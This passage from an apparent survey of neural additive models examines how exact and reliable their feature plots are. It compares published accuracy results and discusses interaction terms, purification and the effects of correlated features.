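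The plots also give some idea of how far to trust each curve. Agarwal and colleagues train many NAMs on different random splits of the data, 20 for each accuracy test and up to 100 for the plots. They overlay all the curves as thin, semi-transparent lines on pink bars that are darker where there are more data. The lines tend to spread apart where the bars are pale. Curves that agree closely can still be wrong, because all the models learn from the same dataset and will reproduce its errors.

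### How exact the plots are

Agarwal and colleagues call the plots "an *exact* description" of the model's computation, and contrast NAMs with post-hoc methods such as LIME. The claim is largely justified, because the score is only the sum of the heights of the curves.

The plotted curve is an approximation. In the software package stream, for example, the plotting code computes a continuous feature's curve at 250 evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. For a feature that runs from −1 to 1, those values are 0.008 apart. Two ExUs with w = 6 could create a spike only 0.005 wide, which might fall between two plotted points and still change the prediction for anyone whose value lay within the spike. Strong regularisation makes such spikes unlikely, and plotting every value in the data would reveal any that affect a known case. The plot also ends where the data end, but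 the network will still return a contribution for a patient older than any in the training data.

The claim can easily be made true by construction. According to *NAMs*, a set of slides by Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, the networks are replaced with the graphs after training. If the stored graphs make the predictions, they cannot differ from the model.

A graph completely describes a function of one number, so a reader can follow a prediction from the curves even though nobody can read the thousands of parameters in the network behind each one. This does not work for a SENN, because its weights depend on all the features at once and nobody can plot them in full.

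The graph does not explain why the curve has its shape. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the curves are not causal. For example, a curve that rises with temperature does not show what would happen if doctors lowered a patient's fever. An exact curve can also be hard to read. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, plotted a NAM trained on lending data with only five features and found its curves so uneven that they doubted whether the model was interpretable there.

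### The original results

Agarwal and colleagues compared NAMs with five other methods on four datasets. The task for MIMIC-II, a set of intensive care records, is to predict which patients die. In the table, higher scores are better for MIMIC-II and card fraud, but lower numbers are better for house prices and credit scores because they give the typical error. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees without keeping the features separate.

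| Model | MIMIC-II | Card fraud | California house prices | Credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

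NAMs and EBMs were about equally accurate. The largest gap between them on MIMIC-II and card fraud is 0.005, while a single method's results typically varied by 0.007 or more across parts of the MIMIC-II data. Replacing trees with neural networks therefore did not make additive models more accurate. They did become more accurate when they fitted curves instead of straight lines. On house prices, the NAM closed about 70 percent of the gap between linear regression and the unrestricted network. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from interactions, which none of the additive models in this comparison could represent.

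The measure in the first two columns is probably mislabeled. Agarwal and colleagues call it the area under the precision-recall curve, which is hard to score well on when only 0.17 percent of transactions are fraudulent. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, retrained NAMs on the fraud data and got 0.977 for a different measure, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen fraud higher than a randomly chosen honest transaction. The two results are so close that the original figures are most likely ROC areas too.

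### Several tasks in one model

NAMs were no more accurate than EBMs, so the argument for them depends more on what else neural networks can do, such as multitask learning. In multitask learning, one model learns several related predictions. Agarwal and colleagues give each feature several networks, which all the tasks share, and each task takes its own weighted sum of them. Each task still has a single curve per feature, so the model is as readable as a single-task NAM. Agarwal and colleagues write that no major software for boosted trees offered multitask learning.

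The multitask NAM was compared with separate NAMs on six artificial tasks with three features. The first two features had the same effect in every task. The third feature's effect differed between tasks, but was always built from the same two wavy curves, added or subtracted. With 2,500 training examples, the separate NAMs had an average mean squared error of 1.083 and the multitask NAM had 0.712, which is 34 percent lower. The multitask NAM did better in 119 of 120 comparisons.

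The improvement is larger than 34 percent suggests, because random noise in the targets made much of the error unavoidable. If the reported 5/6 is the noise's standard deviation, the noise adds about 0.69 to every model's error, and the avoidable part fell from about 0.39 to 0.02. But these tasks were designed to share curves. When Agarwal and colleagues treated men and women as separate tasks in the COMPAS data, the area under the ROC curve rose only from 0.737 to 0.739.

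A NAM can also output the parameters of another model, because it can be trained by backpropagation. Agarwal and colleagues used data from more than 3,000 Covid-19 patients to train a NAM that outputs the parameters of a model of mortality under each treatment. One of its curves suggests that the benefit of anticoagulants shrinks as a marker of inflammation rises. Like a SENN, the combined model has weights that depend on the patient, but a reader can plot how each weight depends on each feature. This would largely address the reviewer's complaint that SENNs only move the uninterpretable part into θ(x), although it restricts each weight to an additive function of the features.

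### Sharing curves between features

A separate network for every feature becomes expensive when there are many features. Radenovic and colleagues developed the neural basis model (NBM), in which one network with a single input and B outputs serves all the features. Its outputs h₁ to h_B are basis functions, the common ingredients of all the curves, and each feature has its own recipe:

fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ₁h₁(xᵢ) + aᵢ₂h₂(xᵢ) + … + aᵢ_B h_B(xᵢ).

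They recommend 100 basis functions. On the credit-score data, with 39 features, the NBM had 68,000 parameters, compared with 262,000 for the NAM. On the California house-price data, with eight features, the NBM was slightly larger than the NAM. The NBM was more accurate on every dataset they tried, usually by a small margin. On the California data, its error was 0.564, compared with 0.572 for the NAM.

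NBM curves also varied less than NAM curves when Radenovic and colleagues trained each kind of model 100 times on the California data, with different random starting values. The average standard deviation of the curves was 0.20 for NBMs and 0.99 for NAMs, and most of the difference arose where there were few data. Radenovic and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one for someone who trains only one model. But in Agarwal and colleagues' plots, readers can see where data are sparse because the lines spread out. The NBM has no more data in those places. Its curves agree there because they are built from shared functions that the model learned from other features and other values, so a reader who relies on the spread would be more confident without a better reason.

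Zhang and colleagues simplify the networks further. Their basis functions are 100 cosine waves chosen in advance, and training only sets how much of each wave goes into each curve. With enough waves, this approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby inputs have similar outputs. The credit-score model needs only 3,901 parameters. Training has a single best solution, so repeating it gives the same curves, whereas for the other methods Zhang and colleagues had to choose one run to display. No additive model was clearly the best across their fourteen datasets, which suggests that a NAM often doesn't need deep networks to learn its one-dimensional curves.

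### Putting error bands on the curves

Gaussian processes are a common way to get error bands, but Zhang and colleagues compute only the best-fitting curves. Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023) add bands to the NAM itself in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*. They assume that the parameters of each feature network are probably close to zero, and the strength of this assumption, λ, is separate for each feature. After training, they estimate how far the parameters could move without making the fit much worse. The band is wide where such moves would change the curve a lot. The method also learns λ from the training data. A large λ flattens a feature's curve to zero, which removes the feature from the model.

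In a test on artificial data, the ordinary NAM fitted the noise and produced a jumpy curve for a feature that had no effect on the outcome, while the Bayesian version correctly produced a flat one. On intensive-care data from the MIMIC-III database, the area under the ROC curve was 0.776 for the ordinary NAM and 0.796 for the Bayesian version. Bouchiat and colleagues list the contributions for one patient under both models, and the Bayesian list is much shorter. The comparison isn't quite even, because they filtered the lists differently, leaving out NAM contributions below 0.1 and Bayesian contributions whose uncertainty bands included zero.

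The bands rest on the assumption that uncertainty about one curve is unrelated to uncertainty about another, which lets the variances of the contributions be added. When two features are correlated, however, the data may allow one curve to rise as long as the other falls, and separate bands cannot show this. Bouchiat and colleagues acknowledge that the true uncertainties can be linked, and use these links to look for interactions.

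A band of this kind covers only the uncertainty that more data could reduce. Outcomes also vary among people with identical features. *EviNAM* (Schleibaum, Teusch and colleagues, 2026) estimates both kinds of uncertainty at once by having the networks output the parameters of a probability distribution instead of a single prediction. Some of these parameters must be positive. The usual solution is to pass the sum of the features' outputs through a function that is always positive, but then the contributions no longer add up to the final value. *EviNAM* applies the function to each feature's output before adding them, so the uncertainty can also be broken down by feature.

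That restriction can reduce accuracy. In the classifier, every contribution to the evidence for a class is positive, so no feature can count directly against a class. In a letter-recognition test, the classifier was 48 percent accurate, compared with 88 percent for an ensemble of ordinary NAMs. On 24 datasets with numerical targets, typical errors were mostly close to those of the other additive models.

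All these versions can learn curves of almost any shape. *BAM* (2026) argues that this flexibility can make the curves hard to interpret, and restricts them to short formulas.

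## Interactions: what a sum of single-feature curves leaves out

A NAM's curves can take almost any shape, including jumps, but their sum cannot represent an interaction, as the lender example showed. A calculation with four values determines whether a function can be written as such a sum, which has little to do with how complicated the function is.

### The condition for additivity

A function of two features is additive if it equals s(a) + t(b) for some pair of curves s and t. This is the case exactly when

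f(a, b) − f(a, b′) − f(a′, b) + f(a′, b′) = 0

for all values a and a′ of one feature and b and b′ of the other. In an additive function, s(a), s(a′), t(b) and t(b′) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels. To prove the reverse, hold a′ and b′ fixed at any reference values and rearrange the equation:

f(a, b) = f(a, b′) + f(a′, b) − f(a′, b′).

The first term on the right changes only with a, the second changes only with b, and the third is a constant, so f is a sum of two curves.

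In other words, moving from b′ to b must change the score by the same amount at every value of a. The self-explaining lender model, (0.5d)·a + 0.3d, fails this test. Raising the debt from $10,000 to $30,000 increases the score by 2.6 (from 1.3 to 3.9) with two missed payments, but by only 0.6 (from 0.3 to 0.9) with none. The difference between these increases is 3.9 − 1.3 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.0 instead of zero.

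For functions of many features, Di Cecco proves in *The Quadrilateral Loss* that it is enough to run the same test on each feature in turn, treating all the other features together as b. The proof assumes that every combination of feature values is possible.

The condition applies to the score, so whether it holds depends on the link function. With a logit link, a NAM can exactly represent effects that multiply the odds.

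### XOR and AND

The functions XOR and AND show how much an additive model can lose. Each takes two features coded as 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. XOR is 1 when exactly one feature is 1, and AND is 1 only when both are.

| a | b | XOR | Best additive fit to XOR | AND | Best additive fit to AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
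| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

In this setting, the curve that minimizes squared error for a feature is the average outcome at each of the feature's values, minus the overall average. XOR averages 0.5 whether a is 0 or 1, and likewise for b, so both curves are flat and the best additive fit is the constant 0.5. Its mean squared error is 0.25, the same as the variance of XOR, so it explains none of the variance.

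AND averages 0 when a is 0 and 0.5 when a is 1, around an overall average of 0.25. Each feature's curve therefore subtracts 0.25 when the feature is 0 and adds 0.25 when it is 1. The additive fit is off by 0.25 on every input, so its mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of AND is 3/16, so the fit explains two thirds of it.

Neither more data nor a larger network can improve on these figures. The curve for a two-valued feature has only two heights, and a very small network can already set both. More data would only make the estimates of the averages more precise.

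XOR also shows that a feature with a flat curve can still be relevant. Once b is known, a completely determines the outcome, yet a NAM's curves for both features would be flat. Removing both features because their curves were flat would discard all the information about the outcome.

With a logit link, an additive model can closely approximate AND but still cannot represent XOR. The additive score 10(a + b − 1.5) is 5 when both features are 1 and at most −5 otherwise, which gives probabilities of 0.993 and at most 0.007. XOR would need positive scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and negative scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the condition above requires the first two scores to have the same sum as the other two, so an additive score can classify at most three of the four cases correctly.

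### Adding two-feature terms

The usual remedy is to add terms that depend on two features at once. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed models of the form

g(μ) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

which they called GA²Ms. A reader can still see each new term in full, as a heat map with one feature along each axis and a colour for the contribution at every point. For XOR, a single heat map of four squares would show the whole function.

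The difficulty is that n features have n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Eight features have 28 pairs, 39 have 741, and a thousand have almost half a million. Lou and colleagues therefore include only some pairs. In the basic version of their method, they fit the best additive model and calculate its residuals, the part of each outcome that the model doesn't explain. They then fit a small model to the residuals for each pair not yet included. They add the pair that reduces the error most, refit the whole model, and repeat until accuracy stops improving.

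Fitting a full model for every pair takes too long, so a faster method called FAST ranks the pairs instead. It cuts each feature's range once, which divides the data into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. FAST tries all possible cuts and scores the pair by the lowest error. Running totals of the data make each attempt very quick. On XOR, the residuals after the additive fit are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and one cut per feature captures them perfectly. A fine checkerboard pattern would be harder for FAST to detect, because positive and negative residuals would nearly cancel within each quadrant.

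Correlated features can also produce false pairs. If x₂ interacts with x₃, and x₁ is highly correlated with x₃, then x₂ may appear to interact with x₁. Lou and colleagues expect the false pair to become less important once the true pair is added and the model is refit.

They report that GA²Ms came close to the accuracy of unrestricted models on many of their datasets and sometimes exceeded it. They suggest this is because functions of many features at once are hard to estimate from limited data, so an unrestricted model may gain little from being able to represent them.

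A model with pair terms can still miss an interaction among three features. Suppose three features are each 0 or 1, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the outcome is 1 when an odd number of the features are 1 and 0 otherwise. Whatever values any two of the features take, the outcome still averages 0.5, so every heat map is blank and the best GA²M is again a constant.

### The same predictions, split in different ways

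Pair terms also make the plots ambiguous. A heat map can represent any effect that a curve can, so part of a feature's effect can move from its curve into a heat map, or back, without changing any prediction. The table illustrates this with three ways of writing AND, listing the contributions when both features are 1.

| Version of AND | Constant | Curve for a | Curve for b | Pair term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
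| Everything in the pair term | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Large curves and a correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Purified | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the second version, the curves are a and b, and the pair term is −1 unless both features are 0. Both versions return the same output for every input, but a reader would conclude from the first that neither feature matters alone and that they reinforce each other, and from the second that each matters a great deal and that their effects partly cancel.

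*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) defines an interaction as only the variation that the single-feature curves cannot explain. This definition corresponds to the functional ANOVA, a standard statistical decomposition that leaves as little variance as possible in the pair terms. In practice, every row and column of a heat map must average zero, weighted by how common each combination of feature values is.

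To purify a model, Lengerich and colleagues move the averages out of the heat maps. For the first version of AND, the pair term is a table with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), one for each value of a. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The row averages are 0 and 0.5. Subtract them from the table and add them to the curve for a. The rows become (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5).
2. The column averages are now −0.25 and 0.25. Move them to the curve for b. The rows become (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25).
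3. The curve for a averages 0.25. Move that to the constant.

The values left in the heat map are those of XOR minus its average, multiplied by −1/2. Purifying OR, which is 1 when at least one feature is 1, leaves the same pattern with the opposite sign. Lengerich and colleagues therefore describe the interaction in AND and OR as the same, although their own formulas give the two opposite signs.

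When the combinations are equally common, one pass over the rows and columns is enough. Otherwise, moving the column averages can change the row averages, and the procedure has to be repeated. Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges and that the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. The method is exact for models built from trees, whose heat maps consist of rectangles of constant height. For other models, they suggest first approximating the heat map with rectangles. When they applied purification to models trained on several real datasets, the effects before and after differed widely and sometimes contradicted each other.

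The *purify* function in InterpretML, a software package for EBMs, carries out these steps on a finished model. *pureGAM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds the same condition into the model, which then needs no correction after training.

Purification gives a unique answer only for a given distribution of data. If a and b are independent and each is 1 in 90 percent of cases, the purified pair term accounts for about 5 percent of the variance of a AND b. If each is 1 in only 10 percent of cases, it accounts for about 82 percent. A model without pair terms would therefore capture nearly all of the same function's variation in the first population but miss most of it in the second. Lengerich and colleagues insist that researchers specify the distribution before they interpret an effect, and they offer several ways to estimate it. If a hospital applies a model to a different group of patients,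 the purified curves may have to change even if the model does not.

### What pair terms add to neural models

NODE-GAM, published in 2022, builds its curves from decision trees trained like a neural network, and its extension NODE-GA²M adds pair terms. *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) compares both with NAMs, NAMs with pair terms, and a new model, the Neural Additive Expert (NAE). The columns for house prices and song years show errors, so lower is better. The other columns show the area under the ROC curve, where higher is better.

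| Model | House prices | MIMIC-II | MIMIC-III | Income | Card fraud | Song year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | 0.572 | 0.834 | 0.813 | 0.910 | 0.977 | 85.25 |
| NAM with pair terms | 0.492 | 0.843 | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.985 | 79.80 |
| NODE-GAM | 0.558 | 0.832 | 0.814 | 0.927 | 0.981 | 85.09 |
| NODE-GA²M | 0.476 | 0.846 | 0.822 | 0.923 | 0.986 | 79.57 |
| NAE | 0.451 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.927 | 0.982 | 78.66 |
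| XGBoost | 0.443 | 0.844 | 0.819 | 0.928 | 0.978 | 78.53 |

Pair terms reduce the NAM's error on California house prices by 14 percent. *ProtoNAM* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, improved the single-feature curves and lowered the error by only about 3 percent, from 0.572 to 0.553. This supports the earlier guess that most of the gap between NAMs and unrestricted models on these data comes from interactions. But on the two sets of intensive-care records, the gain from pair terms is at most 0.014, about the size of the spread between repeated runs. On the income data, NODE-GA²M did slightly worse than NODE-GAM.

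Heat maps make the model harder to read. To see fully how a GA²M uses latitude, a user has to combine the curve for latitude with every heat map that includes it. That is manageable with three or four heat maps, but a full set for eight features has 28.

### Several curves per feature

NAEs are designed to keep one plot per feature. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, that receive only that feature, so each expert produces an ordinary curve. A gate takes in all the features and computes nonnegative weights that add up to 1 across each feature's experts. A feature's contribution is the weighted average of its experts' outputs, and the score is the sum of the contributions.

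Xiong and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the outcome follows a wave along one feature, and a second feature determines whether the wave is upside down. The wave disappears when averaged over the second feature, much as XOR does. The NAM drew a nearly straight line, while the NAE recovered both versions of the wave. They also proved that an NAE with enough experts can approximate any GA²M as closely as desired.

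The plot for a feature shows a band between its lowest and highest experts instead of a single curve. The feature's contribution is a weighted average of the experts' outputs, so it cannot fall outside the band, even for combinations of features absent from the training data. With house prices, for example, the band is wide at longitudes between −120 and −119, where the interaction with latitude indicates that coastal locations raise the price while others may lower it.

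But the band does not show where a given case will fall within it. Xiong and colleagues count one plot per feature as a complete explanation and contrast it with the many heat maps of a GA²M. The comparison is uneven, because a reader can calculate a GA²M's prediction from its plots but needs the gate as well to calculate an NAE's. An NAE resembles a SENN in this respect, since a SENN's weights also come from the whole input.

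The plots can also attribute an effect to the wrong feature. To reproduce XOR, an NAE could give feature a two experts, one that outputs a and one that outputs 1 − a, and let the gate choose between them according to b. The plot for a would show a band from 0 to 1 and the plot for b a flat line at zero, even though the two features play identical roles in XOR. Another NAE could make the same predictions with the roles reversed.

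A penalty with strength λ pulls the experts of each feature together. To track its effect, Xiong and colleagues measure the share of the variation in each feature's contribution that the feature's own value explains. They average this share over the features, and for a NAM it equals 1.

| λ | Additivity | Error on house prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
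| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

At λ = 0.1, the setting in the main experiments, other features account for about 44 percent of the variation in a typical feature's contribution. When the penalty makes the model fully additive, the error rises to 0.582, slightly above the NAM's 0.572. The NAE's advantage on these data therefore comes from interactions, not from better single-feature curves.

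*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) replaces the gate with visible rules. Its model, CALM, also has several curves per feature, but each applies in a stated region. On bike rental data, the hour of the day has separate curves for working days and other days, temperature has separate curves for different hours, and humidity has a single curve. A reader can pick the right curve for each feature and add up the heights. CALM closes 83 percent of the gap in error between a GAM and a GA²M on these data. However, a feature's plot is no longer guaranteed to contain its whole effect. When the hour passes a certain point, the model switches to a different temperature curve, and the score can jump in a way that the hour's own curve does not show. CALM's plots mark these points with a dotted line and an arrow for the direction of the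 jump.

### Simple shapes for pairs of features

Koike allows only a single hill or valley per term in *BAM*, so that people can check each heat map against what experts know. Eight numbers describe each hill or valley: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its rotation, and its width in four directions. Training also selects the two features for each term. It starts with a weighted mix of all the features and gradually forces the weights towards a single feature for each axis. Because the result depends on the random starting values, Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the version with the lowest training error.

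A model of survival on the Titanic needs only three terms. The first raises the score most for women in first class, the second lowers it for adults in third class, and the third raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the terms contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Adding the constant of −0.010 gives a score of about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13 percent chance of survival.

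Koike's comparison does not include a NAM, so the table below uses an EBM without pair terms instead. The first three columns show errors, so lower is better there, and higher is better in the others.

| Model | Bike rentals | House prices | White wine | Titanic | Income | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM without pair terms | 99.8 | 0.550 | 0.698 | 0.857 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| BAM with 15 terms | 66.0 | 0.589 | 0.721 | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
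| EBM with pair terms | 49.4 | 0.462 | 0.667 | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.831 |

On bike rentals, 15 hills and valleys close about two thirds of the gap between the EBM without pair terms and the EBM with them. The EBM with pair terms uses five heat maps per feature by default, so with 13 features there would be 65 heat maps and 13 curves to read. But on house prices, the simple shapes did worse than even the EBM without interactions, probably because a few smooth hills cannot fit the sharp rises around California's cities.

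BAM does not have a single curve for each feature. In the Titanic model, passenger class appears in two of the three terms, so a reader has to combine them to see its effect. Koike leaves for future work the question of whether different sets of hills could produce the same predictions. The argument that people find these shapes easier to understand is based on example plots and was not tested on users.

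### One product and one sum

Wang (2025), in *Multiplicative-Additive Constrained Models*, adds a single product to the sum:

f(x) = m₁(x₁) · m₂(x₂) · … · mₙ(xₙ) + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₙ(xₙ).

Each feature has two curves, one for the product and one for the sum, so n features need 2n plots, however many of them interact. This form can represent the self-explaining lender model, with 0.5ad as the product and 0.3d in the sum. It can also represent XOR, which equals a + b − 2ab, and the three-feature odd-or-even example that no GA²M could represent.

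But the model has only one product, so it cannot represent a function as simple as x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. For the product to contain x₁x₂ at every value of x₃ and x₄, the curves m₃ and m₄ would have to be constant, and then the model could not represent x₃x₄. A GA²M can represent this function with two heat maps.

On California house prices, the model's typical error was about $52,600, compared with $56,400 for a NAM. This 7 percent reduction is about half the 14 percent that pair terms achieved in Xiong and colleagues' comparison. On a stroke dataset, the areas under the ROC curve were 0.821 and 0.819, no real difference given the variation between runs.

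To read the effect of one feature, a user must know α, the product of all the other features' curves. The feature contributes α·mᵢ(xᵢ) + sᵢ(xᵢ), a curve whose shape changes with α. Wang plots ten of these curves for each feature and concedes that this offers only "semi-global interpretability".

The product and the sum can also show opposite effects for the same feature. In a version of the housing data with one extra feature, the age of the houses tends to raise the product and lower the sum. This conflict may mean nothing, because effects can shift between the two parts of the model, much as they can in a GA²M. For example, the function ab + a + b equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, in which the sum is just a constant. It also equals (a + 2)(b + 2) − a − b − 4, in which both features seem to have a negative effect of their own. Wang rescales the curves in the product so that each equals 1 when its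 feature is 0, but both versions remain possible. Choosing between them would require a method like purification.

### Measuring additivity in an ordinary network

All these models allow only kinds of interaction chosen in advance. Di Cecco instead trains an ordinary network with a penalty on its interactions. The penalty applies the four-value test to two rows of data and the two more created by swapping one feature between them. It combines the network's outputs for the four rows as in the additivity condition, and the loss adds λ times the average square of the result. A penalty based on second derivatives would not work for ReLU networks, because their outputs are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives are zero within each piece and the interactions lie at the boundaries between pieces.

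The next table shows mean squared errors, so lower is better. The third row uses λ = 1, the setting Di Cecco recommends. The boosted stumps in the last row are an exactly additive model.

| Model | House prices | Red wine | Abalone | Boston houses | Concrete | Daily bike rentals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.282 | 0.534 | 4.74 | 9.90 | 64.2 | 0.373 |
| NAM | 0.388 | 0.500 | 5.05 | 15.91 | 80.1 | 0.478 |
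| Network with penalty, λ = 1 | 0.328 | 0.448 | 4.40 | 10.65 | 70.4 | 0.377 |
| Boosted stumps | 0.338 | 0.412 | 4.71 | 13.27 | 32.3 | 0.425 |

The penalised network beat the NAM on all six datasets. As measured by the test, it kept 1.6 percent of the ordinary network's interactions on California house prices and 15 percent on average across the six datasets. In a separate experiment with a smaller network, a weak penalty removed 91 percent of the interactions and raised the error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Most of the interactions the network had learned were evidently unnecessary.

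The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the NAM was weak. Its squared error of 0.388 corresponds to a typical error of 0.62 on the scale of the earlier tables, where NAMs scored 0.57. The penalised network's 0.328 also corresponds to 0.57. The data were split differently, but the gain over a well-fitted NAM may be small. The stumps are also additive, and they reached 0.338. This contradicts Di Cecco's inference that additive models can do no better than about 0.39 on these data, which was based on three procedures for fitting additive networks all ending near that value. So nearly half of the gap between this NAM and the ordinary network came from poorly fitted curves, which better training could fix, rather than from missing interactions.

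Leaving out interactions can help on small datasets, where a flexible network tends to learn interactions that are only noise. The stumps had half the ordinary network's error on the concrete dataset, which has 1,030 samples. On records of 303 heart patients, every additive model Di Cecco tried outperformed the ordinary network, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.905 to 0.926, compared with 0.895.

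A penalised network retains a mixture of small interactions among any number of features, and readers get a figure for their overall size but no list of pairs. They can plot the score against one feature while holding the others at their averages, but the curve is only approximately right for other cases. Di Cecco argues that exact additivity can make curves jagged when they have to fit an interaction, and that a smooth curve with a small known error may be easier to understand. This argument depends on users setting λ by how much interaction they will tolerate. When Di Cecco used an automatic search to choose λ for accuracy on house prices, the result was about 0.06, and the network lost most of its additivity.

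The measurement has a weakness when features are correlated. Di Cecco writes that the penalty applies only where there are data, because both original rows are real, but the swapped rows may not be. For example, combining the latitude of San Diego with the longitude of San Francisco puts a house in the Pacific Ocean, and the penalty then restricts what the network predicts there. Lou and colleagues raised a similar objection to an older measure based on partial dependence, saying that it can produce false interactions in regions with little data.

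The penalty also provides a check on methods that rank interactions by size. Di Cecco measured the size of each feature's interactions before the penalty took effect and again at the end of training, in five runs on each of four datasets. The rank correlation between the two measurements averaged only 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. In one run on house prices, the interactions of latitude and longitude were the largest at first but shrank by a factor of more than 1,300. The interactions of average household size started as the smallest, shrank by a factor of 6 and ended as the largest.

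## Correlated features: different curves, the same predictions

Even when there are no interactions and a sum of curves describes the outcome perfectly, the data may not determine the individual curves.

Suppose a lender gets the number of missed payments from two credit bureaus, x₁ from the first and x₂ from the second, and the two numbers always agree. Here are two possible scores:

x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂.

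Both equal 2x₁ for every borrower in the data, so they make the same predictions, and more data of the same kind could never distinguish them. But in the second model, missed payments reported by the second bureau lower the predicted risk. The models' predictions also differ when the bureaus disagree. If the second bureau is late with an update, so that x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model gives a score of 1 and the second gives 3.

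Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It occurs when a curve of one feature, h₁(x₁), exactly or nearly equals a sum of curves of the other features. Adding any multiple of h₁ to the first feature's curve and subtracting the same multiple of the matching curves from the others then barely changes the predictions. In the example, adding 2x₁ and subtracting 2x₂ turns the first model into the second.

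Centring the curves does not help, because it only moves them up or down. If borrowers have missed half a payment on average, centring rewrites the second model as 3(x₁ − 0.5) − (x₂ − 0.5) + 1, and the curve for x₂ still slopes downwards.

Checking the raw features for correlation can also miss the problem. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) drew x₁ from a normal distribution centred on zero and set x₂ = |x₁|. The two features are uncorrelated, but the curve |x₁| reproduces x₂ exactly. When they trained a NAM to predict x₂ from both features, its two learned terms had a correlation of 0.92.

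### When features are nearly the same

Exact copies are rare in real data, but closely related features are common. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a limit on the damage. Let ρ be the highest correlation that any function of one feature can have with any function of the other features. If the outcome really is additive, then

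error in the feature's curve ≤ error in the predictions / (1 − ρ²),

where both errors are mean squares and the second leaves out random noise. The factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is 1.3 at ρ = 0.5, 5.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 50 at ρ = 0.99. It grows because the errors in two closely related terms can cancel in the sum, so the predictions look good while both curves are wrong. For the two credit bureaus ρ is 1, and there is no limit at all.

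Pfeuffer and colleagues also point out that flexible networks can create concurvity in a finite sample even when the features are independent, because two wiggly curves can happen to match at every training point. More data can remove this kind of concurvity, but not the kind that arises because the features carry the same information.

### A penalty on correlated terms

Siems and colleagues tried to reduce concurvity by adding λR⊥ to the training loss, where

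R⊥ = 2/(p(p − 1)) · Σ |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|

and the sum runs over all pairs of the p features. R⊥ is the average strength of the correlation between two terms of the model, from 0 to 1. Training computes it on each batch of data, after a short warm-up without the penalty.

They first tested the penalty on artificial data in which the outcome equals x₁ and x₂ has no effect, with 40 random starts for each setting. When the features were independent, the NAM found the right answer with or without the penalty. When they were identical, the ordinary NAM used both, and the penalised NAM settled on either x₁ or x₂, with no preference. At a correlation of 0.9, the penalised NAM was more likely to choose x₁.

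The real data were six tables: house prices in Boston and California, incomes from the US census, and three sets of hospital records. Siems and colleagues trained NAMs at 50 penalty strengths, with ten random starts at each. On the California data, R⊥ fell from about 0.2 to 0.05 while the typical error rose from 0.59 to 0.66. On the income data, the terms were almost uncorrelated even without the penalty, so it had little correlation to remove.

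They then compared 60 California models with the penalty to 60 without it. The penalty raised the typical test error from about 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues consider this increase modest, but it is about a third of the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues' NAM made over linear regression on the same kind of data.

In return, the curves became simpler and steadier. Without the penalty, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, but with it both curves were nearly flat. The curve for median income, which is mostly unrelated to the other features, hardly changed. Feature importance, measured by the average distance of a feature's curve from zero, generally varied less from run to run. This was clearest for strongly correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude, or bedrooms and households.

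But the importances of these paired features formed two clusters, because the penalty encourages the model to rely on one feature of a pair. Which one it relies on depends on the random initialization, and the curves from a single model would not show that another run might rely on the other feature.

A standard penalty on the size of the terms also removes redundant features, but here it flattened the peaks in the latitude curve at San Francisco and Los Angeles and gave a larger error.

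### What uncorrelated terms leave open

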